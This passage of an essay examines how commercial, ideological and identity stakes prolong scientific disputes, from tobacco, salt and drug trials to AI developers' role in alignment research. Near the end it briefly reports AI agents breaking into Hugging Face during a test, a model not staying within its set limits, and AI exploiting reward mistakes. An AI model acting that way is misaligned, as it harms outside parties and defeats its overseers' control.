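With full trust, both sceptics would have changed their minds and started using the new treatment. With distrust, they still move in the right direction, but the believer moves further, so the gap widens. The sceptic who started at 20% is now more than 50 points from the believer and ignores whatever the believer finds next. She also learns nothing from her own patients, because they all get the old treatment. The split is then stable however many experiments the believers run, because the sceptics don't listen to the only people producing useful evidence.

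About half of the simulations ended in a split like this, while 40% ended in agreement on the better treatment and 10% in agreement on the worse one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these figures too seriously, since they depend on the model's settings. They also counted a single holdout as a split, so some of the split communities didn't contain two camps. With milder distrust, where nobody ignored anyone completely, the scientists always agreed eventually but took two or three times as long. The camps moved furthest apart when scientists became so suspicious that they treated an opponent's result as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

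Telling scientists simply to trust one another would be bad advice if some of them were biased. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a 2015 model by Holman and Bruner in which one member of the community always produced skewed results, and the others did better if they could learn to discount those results. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists should discount sources whose results keep differing from most other people's, whatever those sources believe. That rule is better, but it could also count against the first person to use a better method.

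The model also suggests how accusations about stakes could prolong a dispute. Hereditarians and their opponents attribute each other's findings to politics, sometimes with some justification. But someone who concludes from one biased study that a whole camp is untrustworthy will also ignore that camp's sound studies, including those that could have changed their mind.

### The case for some stubbornness

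Scientists who agree too quickly can also get stuck on the wrong theory. If the first few trials of a good treatment go badly by chance and everyone hears about them, everyone may return to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the evidence that would show the mistake. Zollman (2009) argued in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* that a community therefore needs people to keep working on different theories for a while. This diversity can last longer if scientists hear about fewer of one another's results, or if some start with such strong opinions that a little bad luck doesn't discourage them. But if both conditions hold, the scientists may never agree.

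Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method couldn't detect the bacterium that causes most ulcers, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered in the 1980s. On Zollman's account, researchers had dropped the bacterial theory too soon because Palmer's result was so widely accepted.

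Palmer's paper may not have been what turned researchers away from the bacterial theory. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature of the decade before it and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, other laboratories couldn't repeat their findings, and surgery to reduce stomach acid seemed to work. If this account is right, limiting the spread of Palmer's results would not have kept the theory alive. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical cases of harm from too much communication will be hard to find.

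The benefit of poor communication also shrinks in the simulations when the treatments differ slightly more or the community is larger. Zollman's new treatment worked 50.1% of the time, against 50% for the old one. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) compared communities where everyone shared results with communities arranged in a ring, where each scientist heard from only two others. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger communities gained little from the ring even when the treatments were almost equal. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 50.1%, full sharing led to the right answer 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. The ring always led to the right answer but took an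 average of 1,977 rounds.

Temporary diversity was useful in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, but they think there are better ways to get it than keeping scientists ignorant, such as having some researchers keep testing unpopular theories, or demanding more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory.

An identity stake could in principle supply that kind of persistence. But stubborn scientists help in these models because they keep running experiments and share whatever they find. The researchers who ran the Minnesota diet trial left many of their results unpublished, so their field got little of this benefit. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) notes that its question has no easy answer, because arrangements that preserve diversity can also stop scientists from agreeing promptly on a successful theory. The delay also gives a propagandist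 more time to collect misleading results.

### Which features are observed and which are assumed

Several features of the models exist in real science. Companies have withheld unfavourable trials, small studies are common in many fields, drug companies favoured one way of testing heart drugs, and the two sides of the Lyme disease dispute distrust each other. These observations show that the mechanisms could operate, but not how strong they are.

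Laboratory experiments support some of the group behaviour in these models. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a review of this research, reports that groups of people who hear one another's guesses in turn often waste information, as a related model predicts. But individuals don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Some stick to their own evidence when under the rule they should follow the crowd, which can help the people who guess after them. In one experiment from 2015, people in a partly connected network made smaller errors than people who all heard from one another. These experiments were short tasks for volunteers, who had far less to lose by changing their minds than a scientist has after 30 years on one theory.

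The link between distrust and polarization doesn't depend on one particular formula. Zollman describes three other kinds of model in which people pay more attention to those who resemble or agree with them, and all three can produce polarization. But O'Connor and Weatherall chose the strength of distrust in their model without measuring it in any real field, and that strength largely determines how often their scientists split. They also assumed that scientists know exactly how confident their colleagues are.

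The models also assume that scientists choose between just two theories, which fits some real disputes poorly. Ulcer researchers in the 1940s considered acid, stress, personality and inherited weakness, often in combination. People who disagree about diet or intelligence may be arguing about how much each of several causes contributes, so a result that favours one cause doesn't rule out the others.

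Weatherall and colleagues go furthest in applying a model to history. They argue that their simulations and the documentary record together give strong reason to believe that the tobacco industry's strategy helped delay regulation. Most of the support for this claim comes from the documents. A round in the simulation doesn't correspond to a month or a year, so we can't use the model to estimate how long the delay was.

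## When stakes prolong a dispute and when they do not

In each of the five disputes, someone stood to gain from a particular answer, but the evidence that this changed anyone's findings is much stronger in some disputes than in others.

| Dispute | Stake | Stage at which it acted | Evidence that it changed findings | What moved the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat or sugar as the cause of heart disease | Commercial (sugar, dairy); identity (Keys and his colleagues) | Publication, judgment | Weak for the sugar money of the 1960s; strong match between funder and conclusion in recent reviews of diet drinks | Recovery of old trial data; pooled trials |
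| Moderate drinking | Commercial; some ideological | Question, design, policy | Moderate for reviews; slight for the cohort studies they rely on | Better comparison groups; genetic studies |
| Heritability of intelligence | Ideological; recently commercial | Judgment | Weak: politics and opinions go together, but nobody knows which came first | Discovery of the flaws in Burt's data; DNA studies |
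| Schools of macroeconomics | Ideological; identity | Question, judgment | Moderate for particular estimates, with the same doubt about which came first | Recessions and inflation; better ways to isolate the effects of policy |
| Immigration and support for welfare | Ideological | Design | Weak: the effect can disappear when critics restore four omitted teams | Nothing so far |

New evidence or better methods did the most to advance these disputes, and exposing someone's stake in them did little. The sugar industry's letters, for example, contained no new evidence about sugar's effect on the heart.

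These cases can't show that stakes prolong disputes, because people took an interest in them for being both long and high-stakes. A fairer test needs a high-stakes dispute that ended quickly and a long one with little at stake.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Cigarette makers had a large commercial stake in whether smoking causes lung cancer, yet scientists settled the question fairly quickly once they had good data. Isaac Adler suggested a link in 1912, according to *Maintaining momentum*. Progress was slow at first, for reasons that had little to do with industry. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* describes two German studies, from 1939 and 1943, that found most lung cancer patients smoked. English-speaking researchers rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war. *Medicine and the Public* explains that Ernest Kennaway's finding of a connection in Britain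 had little influence because people did not yet accept statistical correlation as an explanation.

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study comparing the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other people. Researchers then followed smokers and non-smokers over time, and by 1954 scientists considered the link between smoking and lung cancer proven, according to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*. People who smoked 35 cigarettes a day were 40 times as likely to die of lung cancer as non-smokers.

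The size of this effect made it very hard to explain away. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who advised the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959, in a passage that *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes, that any such hidden cause would have to be at least as strongly linked to lung cancer as smoking was. It would also have to be at least 40 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, so at most 2.5% of non-smokers could have it. Nobody had found such a cause.

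The same reasoning shows why the dispute over moderate drinking is harder to settle. Before adjustment, non-drinkers died about 1.18 times as often as light drinkers (1/0.85). A hidden cause might therefore need to be only 18% more common among non-drinkers to explain the difference, and poverty or illness could easily be that much more common.

The tobacco industry organised its response just as scientists were reaching agreement that smoking causes cancer. In December 1953 the heads of the main American companies met in New York and hired Hill and Knowlton. The next month the companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, in which they questioned the evidence and promised to fund research. Much of the research they paid for was respectable work on other possible causes of cancer. Scientists did not go back on their conclusion during the decades of industry funding.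 But because the campaign started so late, the case doesn't show that it would have failed if it had begun in 1940.

Policy took far longer than the science. Britain's Royal College of Physicians reported on smoking in 1962, and the US Surgeon General followed in 1964. American cigarette packets carried a health warning from 1966, and broadcast advertising ended in 1971. The tobacco companies reached their main settlement with the American states in 1998. In 2006, 52 years after scientists had considered the matter proven, a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

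The same companies had more success in the scientific literature when they disputed the harm from passive smoking, where the effect was small. Living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly 20–30%, an increase small enough that other differences between households could plausibly explain it. The Surgeon General accepted the link in 1986. But Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews of passive smoking's health effects, published between 1980 and 1995, and found that 39 concluded it was harmless. Authors with tobacco industry ties had written 29 of those 39, and only two of the other 67. The companies may have hired people who already doubted the link, but either way their money prolonged the argument in journals.

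### The interpretation of quantum mechanics

Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what quantum mechanics tells us about the world, although no company or political party gains much from any answer. The theory describes a particle by a wavefunction, which gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Before the measurement the particle seems to be in several states at once, and afterwards it is in only one. Physicists agree on how to calculate the probabilities but not on what is really happening.

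In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 responses. The table gives the main results from *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of *Nature*'s article.

| Interpretation | Main idea | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A particle has no definite properties until someone measures it | 36% |
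| Epistemic | The wavefunction describes what we know, not the world itself | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible result happens, each in a separate universe | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wavefunction sometimes settles into one state without any measurement | 4% |

About 7% of those surveyed responded, so these shares may not represent all physicists, but the division isn't new. At a conference in 2011, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues asked 33 specialists 16 questions, and the specialists' opinions "diverged wildly", according to MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013).

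The dispute over how to interpret quantum mechanics lasts because the interpretations broadly predict the same results, an extreme case of underdetermination. Experiments have made progress where rival views predicted different results. In the 1960s John Bell proposed a test of the idea that particles have definite properties all along and respond only to their immediate surroundings. Experiments with pairs of linked particles have since ruled out that combination. Zeilinger and Alain Aspect, who shared a Nobel prize in 2022 for work on quantum phenomena, still disagree about whether quantum states exist outside our heads.

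Some physicists do have a stake in how quantum mechanics is interpreted. The physicist Renato Renner calls the choice of interpretation "a very deeply emotional thing", and people who have spent a career on one interpretation have an identity stake in it. The founder of Google's quantum computing group has argued that its chip's speed supports the idea of parallel universes, which also makes the chip sound more impressive. But even a physicist with no attachment to any interpretation would have no experiment to show which one is right.

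A long dispute is therefore not evidence of a stake. Stakes may have more effect on how confident people are and how they treat their opponents. People who argue about salt are much less relaxed than *Nature*'s respondents, only 24% of whom thought their favourite interpretation was correct. The others considered it merely adequate or useful.

### Salt

Doctors agree that eating a lot of salt raises blood pressure. They disagree about whether whole populations would live longer if they ate less, because some studies find more deaths both among people who eat very little salt and among those who eat a lot. Food companies have a commercial stake, since salt makes cheap ingredients taste better.

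Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, collected 269 reports on the case for eating less salt, published between 1978 and 2014. Of these, 54% supported it, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive. The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high if both had reached the same conclusion. For example, if a report had a 15% chance of citing one it disagreed with, it would have about a 21% chance of citing a similar one it agreed with.

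The reviews differed even more than the citations. Ten systematic reviews used a total of 48 studies, but if one review included a study, another had a 27% chance of including it too. That chance was 15% for randomised trials. Reviews that supported salt reduction included 44% of the eligible supportive studies, while other reviews included 23%. Each camp could therefore cite a review that favoured its view.

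About five-sixths of the links between co-authors joined people on the same side. Some of that follows from the method, because Trinquart and colleagues inferred authors' positions from the reports they had co-authored. A citation can also be a criticism, and the study didn't assess whether one side's research was better.

These patterns could come from money, conviction or honest differences over which studies to trust. In *The salt wars described but not explained*, Neal (2016) blames both imperfect evidence and commercial interests, and argues that a polarised literature doesn't prove that the science is uncertain. Neal led the Australian branch of a campaign against salt, so he has a stake too. In *Salt and the assault of opinion on evidence*, Ioannidis (2016) suspects that loyalty to an academic opinion can be worse than money. He quotes a scientist who refused to comment on the citation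 study, called it "rubbish" and said that industry had funded most of the papers against salt reduction. Trinquart and colleagues didn't sort the reports by funder, so their study can't test that claim.

The missing evidence is expensive and difficult to get. In 2018 WRAL reported that nobody had run a randomised trial of dietary salt that counted deaths and strokes rather than blood pressure. Daniel Jones, a former president of the American Heart Association who favours low-salt diets, had brought together scientists from both sides to plan one. They concluded that only somewhere like a prison could control people's salt intake tightly enough, according to BuzzFeed News. Salt intake is also hard to measure. *Pathophysiological Mechanisms and Clinical Controversies of Sodium-Induced Hypertension*, a 2026 review, notes that many studies linking low intake to harm estimated intake from single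 urine samples. Studies that collected each person's urine over several 24-hour periods more often found that risk simply rises with salt intake.

In 2021 Neal and colleagues published a trial in 600 Chinese villages, where people who used a salt substitute had fewer strokes and deaths than people who used ordinary salt. This is strong evidence for the substitute. But the substitute contained potassium in place of some of the sodium, and potassium also lowers blood pressure, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from eating less sodium. It also didn't compare low sodium intake with moderate intake, where the two camps disagree most.

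Both camps wanted a decisive trial, so neither side's stake easily explains the lack of one. Even a better trial might not end the dispute. Ioannidis points out that people kept citing the supposed benefits of beta-carotene and vitamin E after large trials had refuted them, though he thinks trials leave people less room to reach the conclusion they want.

### Sponsors and drug trials

Money has a clearer effect on results in medicine. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 75 papers in Cochrane's review compared more than 8,000 trials. Across 25 of those papers, sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies. The ratio for harms was 1.37, but its range, from 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show whether sponsors also made their products look safer.

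One objection is that companies may fund trials of better drugs, or compare their drugs with weaker ones. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that they do both, so she looked at cases where trials with different funders had compared exactly the same antidepressants or antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

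Across all the drugs, effectiveness appeared 49% higher when a drug's manufacturer was involved in the trial. Most of this difference arose because some trials went unpublished. The difference shrank when Oostrom added those trials to the data, and she found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses or patients to suit their drugs. It was also smaller after leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and habits changed around the same time.

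Ioannidis describes a survey of 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants. Only one of the 55 with industry authors included any caveats about the drugs, compared with about half of those without industry involvement. This is good evidence that a commercial stake changes published findings, but weak evidence about how long disputes last, since hiding bad trials can also prevent a dispute that ought to happen.

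### When a leading scientist dies

An identity stake is harder to measure, but it ends when the person who holds it dies. The physicist Max Planck thought that new theories win mainly because their opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea on eminent life scientists who had died early (452 of them in an earlier version of the paper). After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while outsiders who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more on average. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

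Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive. That fits an identity stake, but leaders also influence jobs, money and reputations, and their death ends that influence too. The study measured who published, not whether the leader had been wrong or whether any dispute ended sooner. The 8.6% increase in outsiders' papers suggests that living leaders discourage some outsiders but don't keep most of them out.

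In quantum mechanics, a change of generation hasn't produced agreement. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke down *Nature*'s survey by career stage and found a range of views in every generation.

### Where stakes are likely to matter

The cases suggest that stakes lengthen scientific disputes mainly where decisive evidence is expensive, slow to gather or open to several interpretations. If a study needs a budget of $100 million, as the MACH alcohol trial did, a funder can influence whether it happens and what it measures. If the answer takes decades or the effect is small, interested parties can more easily share results selectively and find fault with unwelcome studies. They had much less opportunity to do this with the evidence on active smoking than with the evidence on passive smoking.

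This conclusion could easily become circular, because someone can look back at any long dispute and decide that the evidence must have been poor. To test it, researchers would have to judge the evidence without knowing how long the dispute lasted, for example from the size of the effect and whether the rival theories predict different observations. A long, high-stakes scientific dispute in which clear evidence could be gathered quickly and cheaply would count against the conclusion. So would finding that, among disputes with equally poor evidence, those with high stakes ended as soon as the others.

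Poor evidence may account for most of the length of long disputes, with stakes adding only a little time. Quantum mechanics has stayed in dispute for a century with almost no stakes, and the gap between heritability estimates is about as large for white blood cell counts as for IQ. But stakes can also make the evidence poor, so the two causes are hard to separate. The sugar industry stopped paying for the rat study, for example, and the alcohol industry's role in the MACH trial helped to end it.

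Slow policy needs a different explanation, because the tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades after the scientific evidence had become strong. They could do this without persuading scientists, as long as legislators, juries and smokers had doubts, or legislators had other reasons to protect a large industry. Better evidence would therefore shorten a scientific dispute more reliably than it would speed up a law.

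Official advice can also come before scientists agree. The World Health Organization recommends that adults eat less than 2 grams of sodium a day, although in 2013 the US Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that such a low intake is beneficial. Most governments have still not set mandatory limits on salt in food. Neal attributes this to the food industry's influence, but a government that doubted the evidence might also have chosen not to set limits.

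## Company interests in AI alignment research

The few companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), also do or pay for much of the research on whether those models are safe. Drug companies with similar control over trials of their products have often left unfavorable results unpublished. It is much harder to establish whether AI developers do anything comparable.

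### What developers gain from each answer

If people believe the risks of AI are small, customers will buy it with fewer worries and governments will have less reason to delay new models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that the companies best placed to notice harm from AI products have economic and reputational incentives to play it down. A company's records of how its model behaves could reveal bias or manipulation, and so help anyone who sues the company.

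But a company can also gain if people believe that the risks are large. A warning that a model could break into a bank's computers also advertises how well the model writes software. Strict rules may hurt smaller rivals most. Suppose every developer had to spend $50 million a year on safety audits. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*, so the audits would cost it about 0.15% of a year's revenue at that rate. A start-up with sales of $20 million couldn't afford them.

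The sugar industry only ever wanted one answer about heart disease, but an AI developer can benefit commercially from saying that AI is safe or that it is dangerous. Critics can therefore explain anything it says as self-interest, treating claims of safety as attempts to protect sales and warnings of danger as advertising. Because self-interest would explain both claims, neither is evidence of it.

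### The charge that Anthropic exaggerates the danger

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and blamed the company for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the adviser role (Fortune, 2026).

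The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* responds to "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every leading developer, an agreed pace among developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. The magazine argues that only established companies could afford to comply with such rules, and that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business.

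Anthropic's replies have mostly not addressed whether the rules it wants would hurt its rivals. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei said in a statement quoted by Newsio (2025) that Anthropic and the administration both wanted AI to benefit Americans and the country to keep its lead. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", but his firm owns part of it, as Fortune (2025) noted.

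The content of Amodei's proposals is a better defence. In a second essay, he asked for laws that would let the government block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release, and these would apply to Anthropic too. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes that essay with great suspicion. He also directed his September proposals at "frontier" companies, so a small firm might escape the rules until it caught up with the leaders. But limiting the pace of every company protects whichever is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was in the lead at the time and preparing to sell shares.

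President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued some 50 years ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stigler's theory is a good reason to check who would bear the cost of each rule, but it can't show that Amodei's warnings are false.

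The dates suggest that he didn't invent the warnings to sell shares. He asked a Senate committee for testing and auditing in 2023, three years before the share offering. Strauss and colleagues also cite a 2016 post that he and Clark wrote for OpenAI, five years before Anthropic existed, about AI systems that exploit mistakes in how designers reward them. As with the Harvard review of sugar, the money seems to have gone to people who already held the view, though it could still affect which remedies they prefer.

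Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still thinks the industry shouldn't police itself. That argument is stronger than the charge of fear-mongering because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### What researchers and donors own

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market debut, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Thousands of current and former employees stood to become millionaires on paper.

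Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, leads its research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) put his wealth at about $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost him around $2 billion. Few scientists in the earlier disputes can have had so much money at stake. But owning shares also gives researchers a reason to look for serious flaws, because they could lose far more if a flaw they overlooked made the model fail in public.

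Amazon owns close to 11% of Anthropic, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns nearly 10%. Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind, so it gains whichever of the two developers does better.

OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. It filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026, so the filing did not make its finances public, as Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) explained. OpenAI said that a listing might take a while, and The Paypers reports that it could come as early as 2027. Its researchers don't have to wait for a listing to sell shares, because the company planned to let employees sell at a price that valued it at $852 billion, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

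Some donors who fund independent alignment research have also invested in AI developers. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's biggest donors, among the investors. If they still hold those shares, a researcher who depends on their grants isn't entirely independent of Anthropic. That influence would be weak unless the donors favoured projects that suited the company, and the investments alone can't show that they did.

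### Who does the research and who approves it

Strauss and colleagues collected 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. Researchers at five companies and six American universities published them between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies produced 383 of the papers, about a third.

The sample leaves out other universities and independent institutes and includes work on subjects such as privacy, so it doesn't show the companies' share of all alignment research. It also doesn't show who paid for the university papers. But company research is cited much more often. In the wider set of papers on generative AI, the companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations, after the researchers divided the credit for joint work.

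The companies also control what other people can study. Outsiders can usually question a leading model, but they often can't see the parts of the system that matter for safety. Only the company has the full records of users' conversations, its safety incident reports and its internal test results. Strauss and colleagues report that universities can sometimes get more access through partnerships, but that the company typically has to approve what they publish. Some developers, such as Meta, have released models that anyone can download and examine. Researchers can use these to test methods, but not to learn how a rival's closed model behaves with millions of users.

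Companies may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general fall in papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. A count of papers can't show whether a company is hiding safety problems or only keeping ways to build better models from its rivals.

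### What companies study less

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once people use a model. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with these subjects. The researchers call this severe neglect, but the universities' share was only 6%. The table converts their counts to rates to make the two groups easier to compare.

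| Subject | Companies, papers per 1,000 | Universities, papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies do about as much research as universities on copyright and addictive design, because hardly anyone studies either. If companies avoided whatever could embarrass them, they should do much less, since developers already face lawsuits in both areas. However, the counts are tiny, with only two company papers on copyright. Companies study factual errors twice as often as universities do, which makes commercial sense because customers want accurate answers. Food companies similarly prefer research on single nutrients that they can add to a product.

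The gap in medicine has a simpler explanation. Universities have medical schools, and AI developers mostly don't.

The search also left out system cards, the reports in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Companies do much of their public reporting on persuasion and misuse there, so the table probably understates their work. Strauss and colleagues have an interest in finding gaps too, since they work for a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies.

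Besides blaming money, they think many company researchers concentrate on the model itself because these researchers believe the greatest danger is a future system that acts on its own. Researchers who believe this may have an ideological or identity stake in alignment research, and many of them believed it before the companies had anything to sell. The companies may therefore have selected one existing group of safety researchers and used their money to make it much larger, as drug companies did with the quicker test for heart drugs.

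### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Companies often report a new model's results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as truthfulness. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether these tests measure anything different from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score, based on tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

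| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model doesn't repeat common false beliefs | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | People would like the model's answers | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers to another model's | 62.1% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

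For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of 81.5%, so TruthfulQA scores are about as closely related to general ability as scores on those two sections are to each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure ability. A developer can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

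A test that tracks ability can still measure something useful. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicines is safer to consult, even if it improved only because it was bigger. Researchers can also use these benchmarks fairly by comparing two safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues answer that people have often dropped restrictions like this once a benchmark became popular. Their results show that a rising score is poor evidence that safety research is keeping up with ability.

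They are less convincing about the causes. They suggest that companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people assume that anything a safety team publishes must be about safety, but they didn't measure how much each contributes. A university researcher who relabels ordinary work as safety research to win a grant also has a commercial stake, though not in any developer's sales.

Researchers at Anthropic led the work behind a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. More capable models generally did worse on it, which makes the industry look worse as it advances. *Safetywashing* also tested benchmarks by its own senior researcher, Dan Hendrycks, and reported an unfavorable result for one of them, a set of images that are hard to classify, which had a 97.9% correlation with ability.

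### Departures from OpenAI

Former employees have described more direct pressure. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, writing in a farewell message that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relied on reporting by Wired. At least one colleague had also left. Unnamed sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about job losses and preferred favorable ones, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

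Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes because it also puts AI into the world. A spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work. OpenAI lists outside economists who work with the team part-time and says it supports independent inquiry.

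Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can hire more economists and still delay an unwelcome paper. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* points out that the team's head reports to Chris Lehane, the executive in charge of global affairs, who is best known for handling political and corporate crises. This gives Lehane responsibility for the company's public image and authority over its research on jobs. It doesn't show that he stopped any particular paper, and nobody has published evidence comparable to the letters from the sugar industry's archive, such as before-and-after drafts of a paper.

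The complaint also concerns economics rather than alignment. The closest case in AI policy is that of Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and wrote that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him because so many people now examined whatever the company released. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

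Departures can change a company's research even if managers never reject a paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of very advanced AI were left. He thought people were giving up one by one. Tech Brew (2026) reported that another researcher, Zoë Hitzig, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, which she expected to weaken the company's promises to users. If the most worried people leave, those who remain will on average be more comfortable with the company's plans, even though none of them has changed their mind. Alignment research as a whole may lose little if those who leave continue it elsewhere. Cunningham, for example, joined METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

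### Decisions that cost money or save it

A company's actions when safety and revenue conflict are better evidence of its interests than its statements. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change suited a company about to seek money from the public. It can also be defended in good faith, because a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But a developer could make that argument at almost any time, so the new policy commits Anthropic to much less than the old one.

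Other decisions held back new models. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

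Both companies presumably gave something up by making these decisions. That doesn't prove they put safety first, because a model that attacks strangers' computers is also bad for business. OpenAI had just learned this in July 2026, when a group of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August, but Hugging Face had already made it public, so silence would have achieved little.

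Anthropic had less need to publish its 2025 report on criminal uses of Claude, including recruitment fraud and malware development. A company that wanted to hide every risk would not have released it. Strauss and colleagues object that such reports focus on users with harmful intentions and omit similar harm from ordinary commercial use. They are right that findings about malicious users are easier to publish, because the company can present itself as having caught the criminals.

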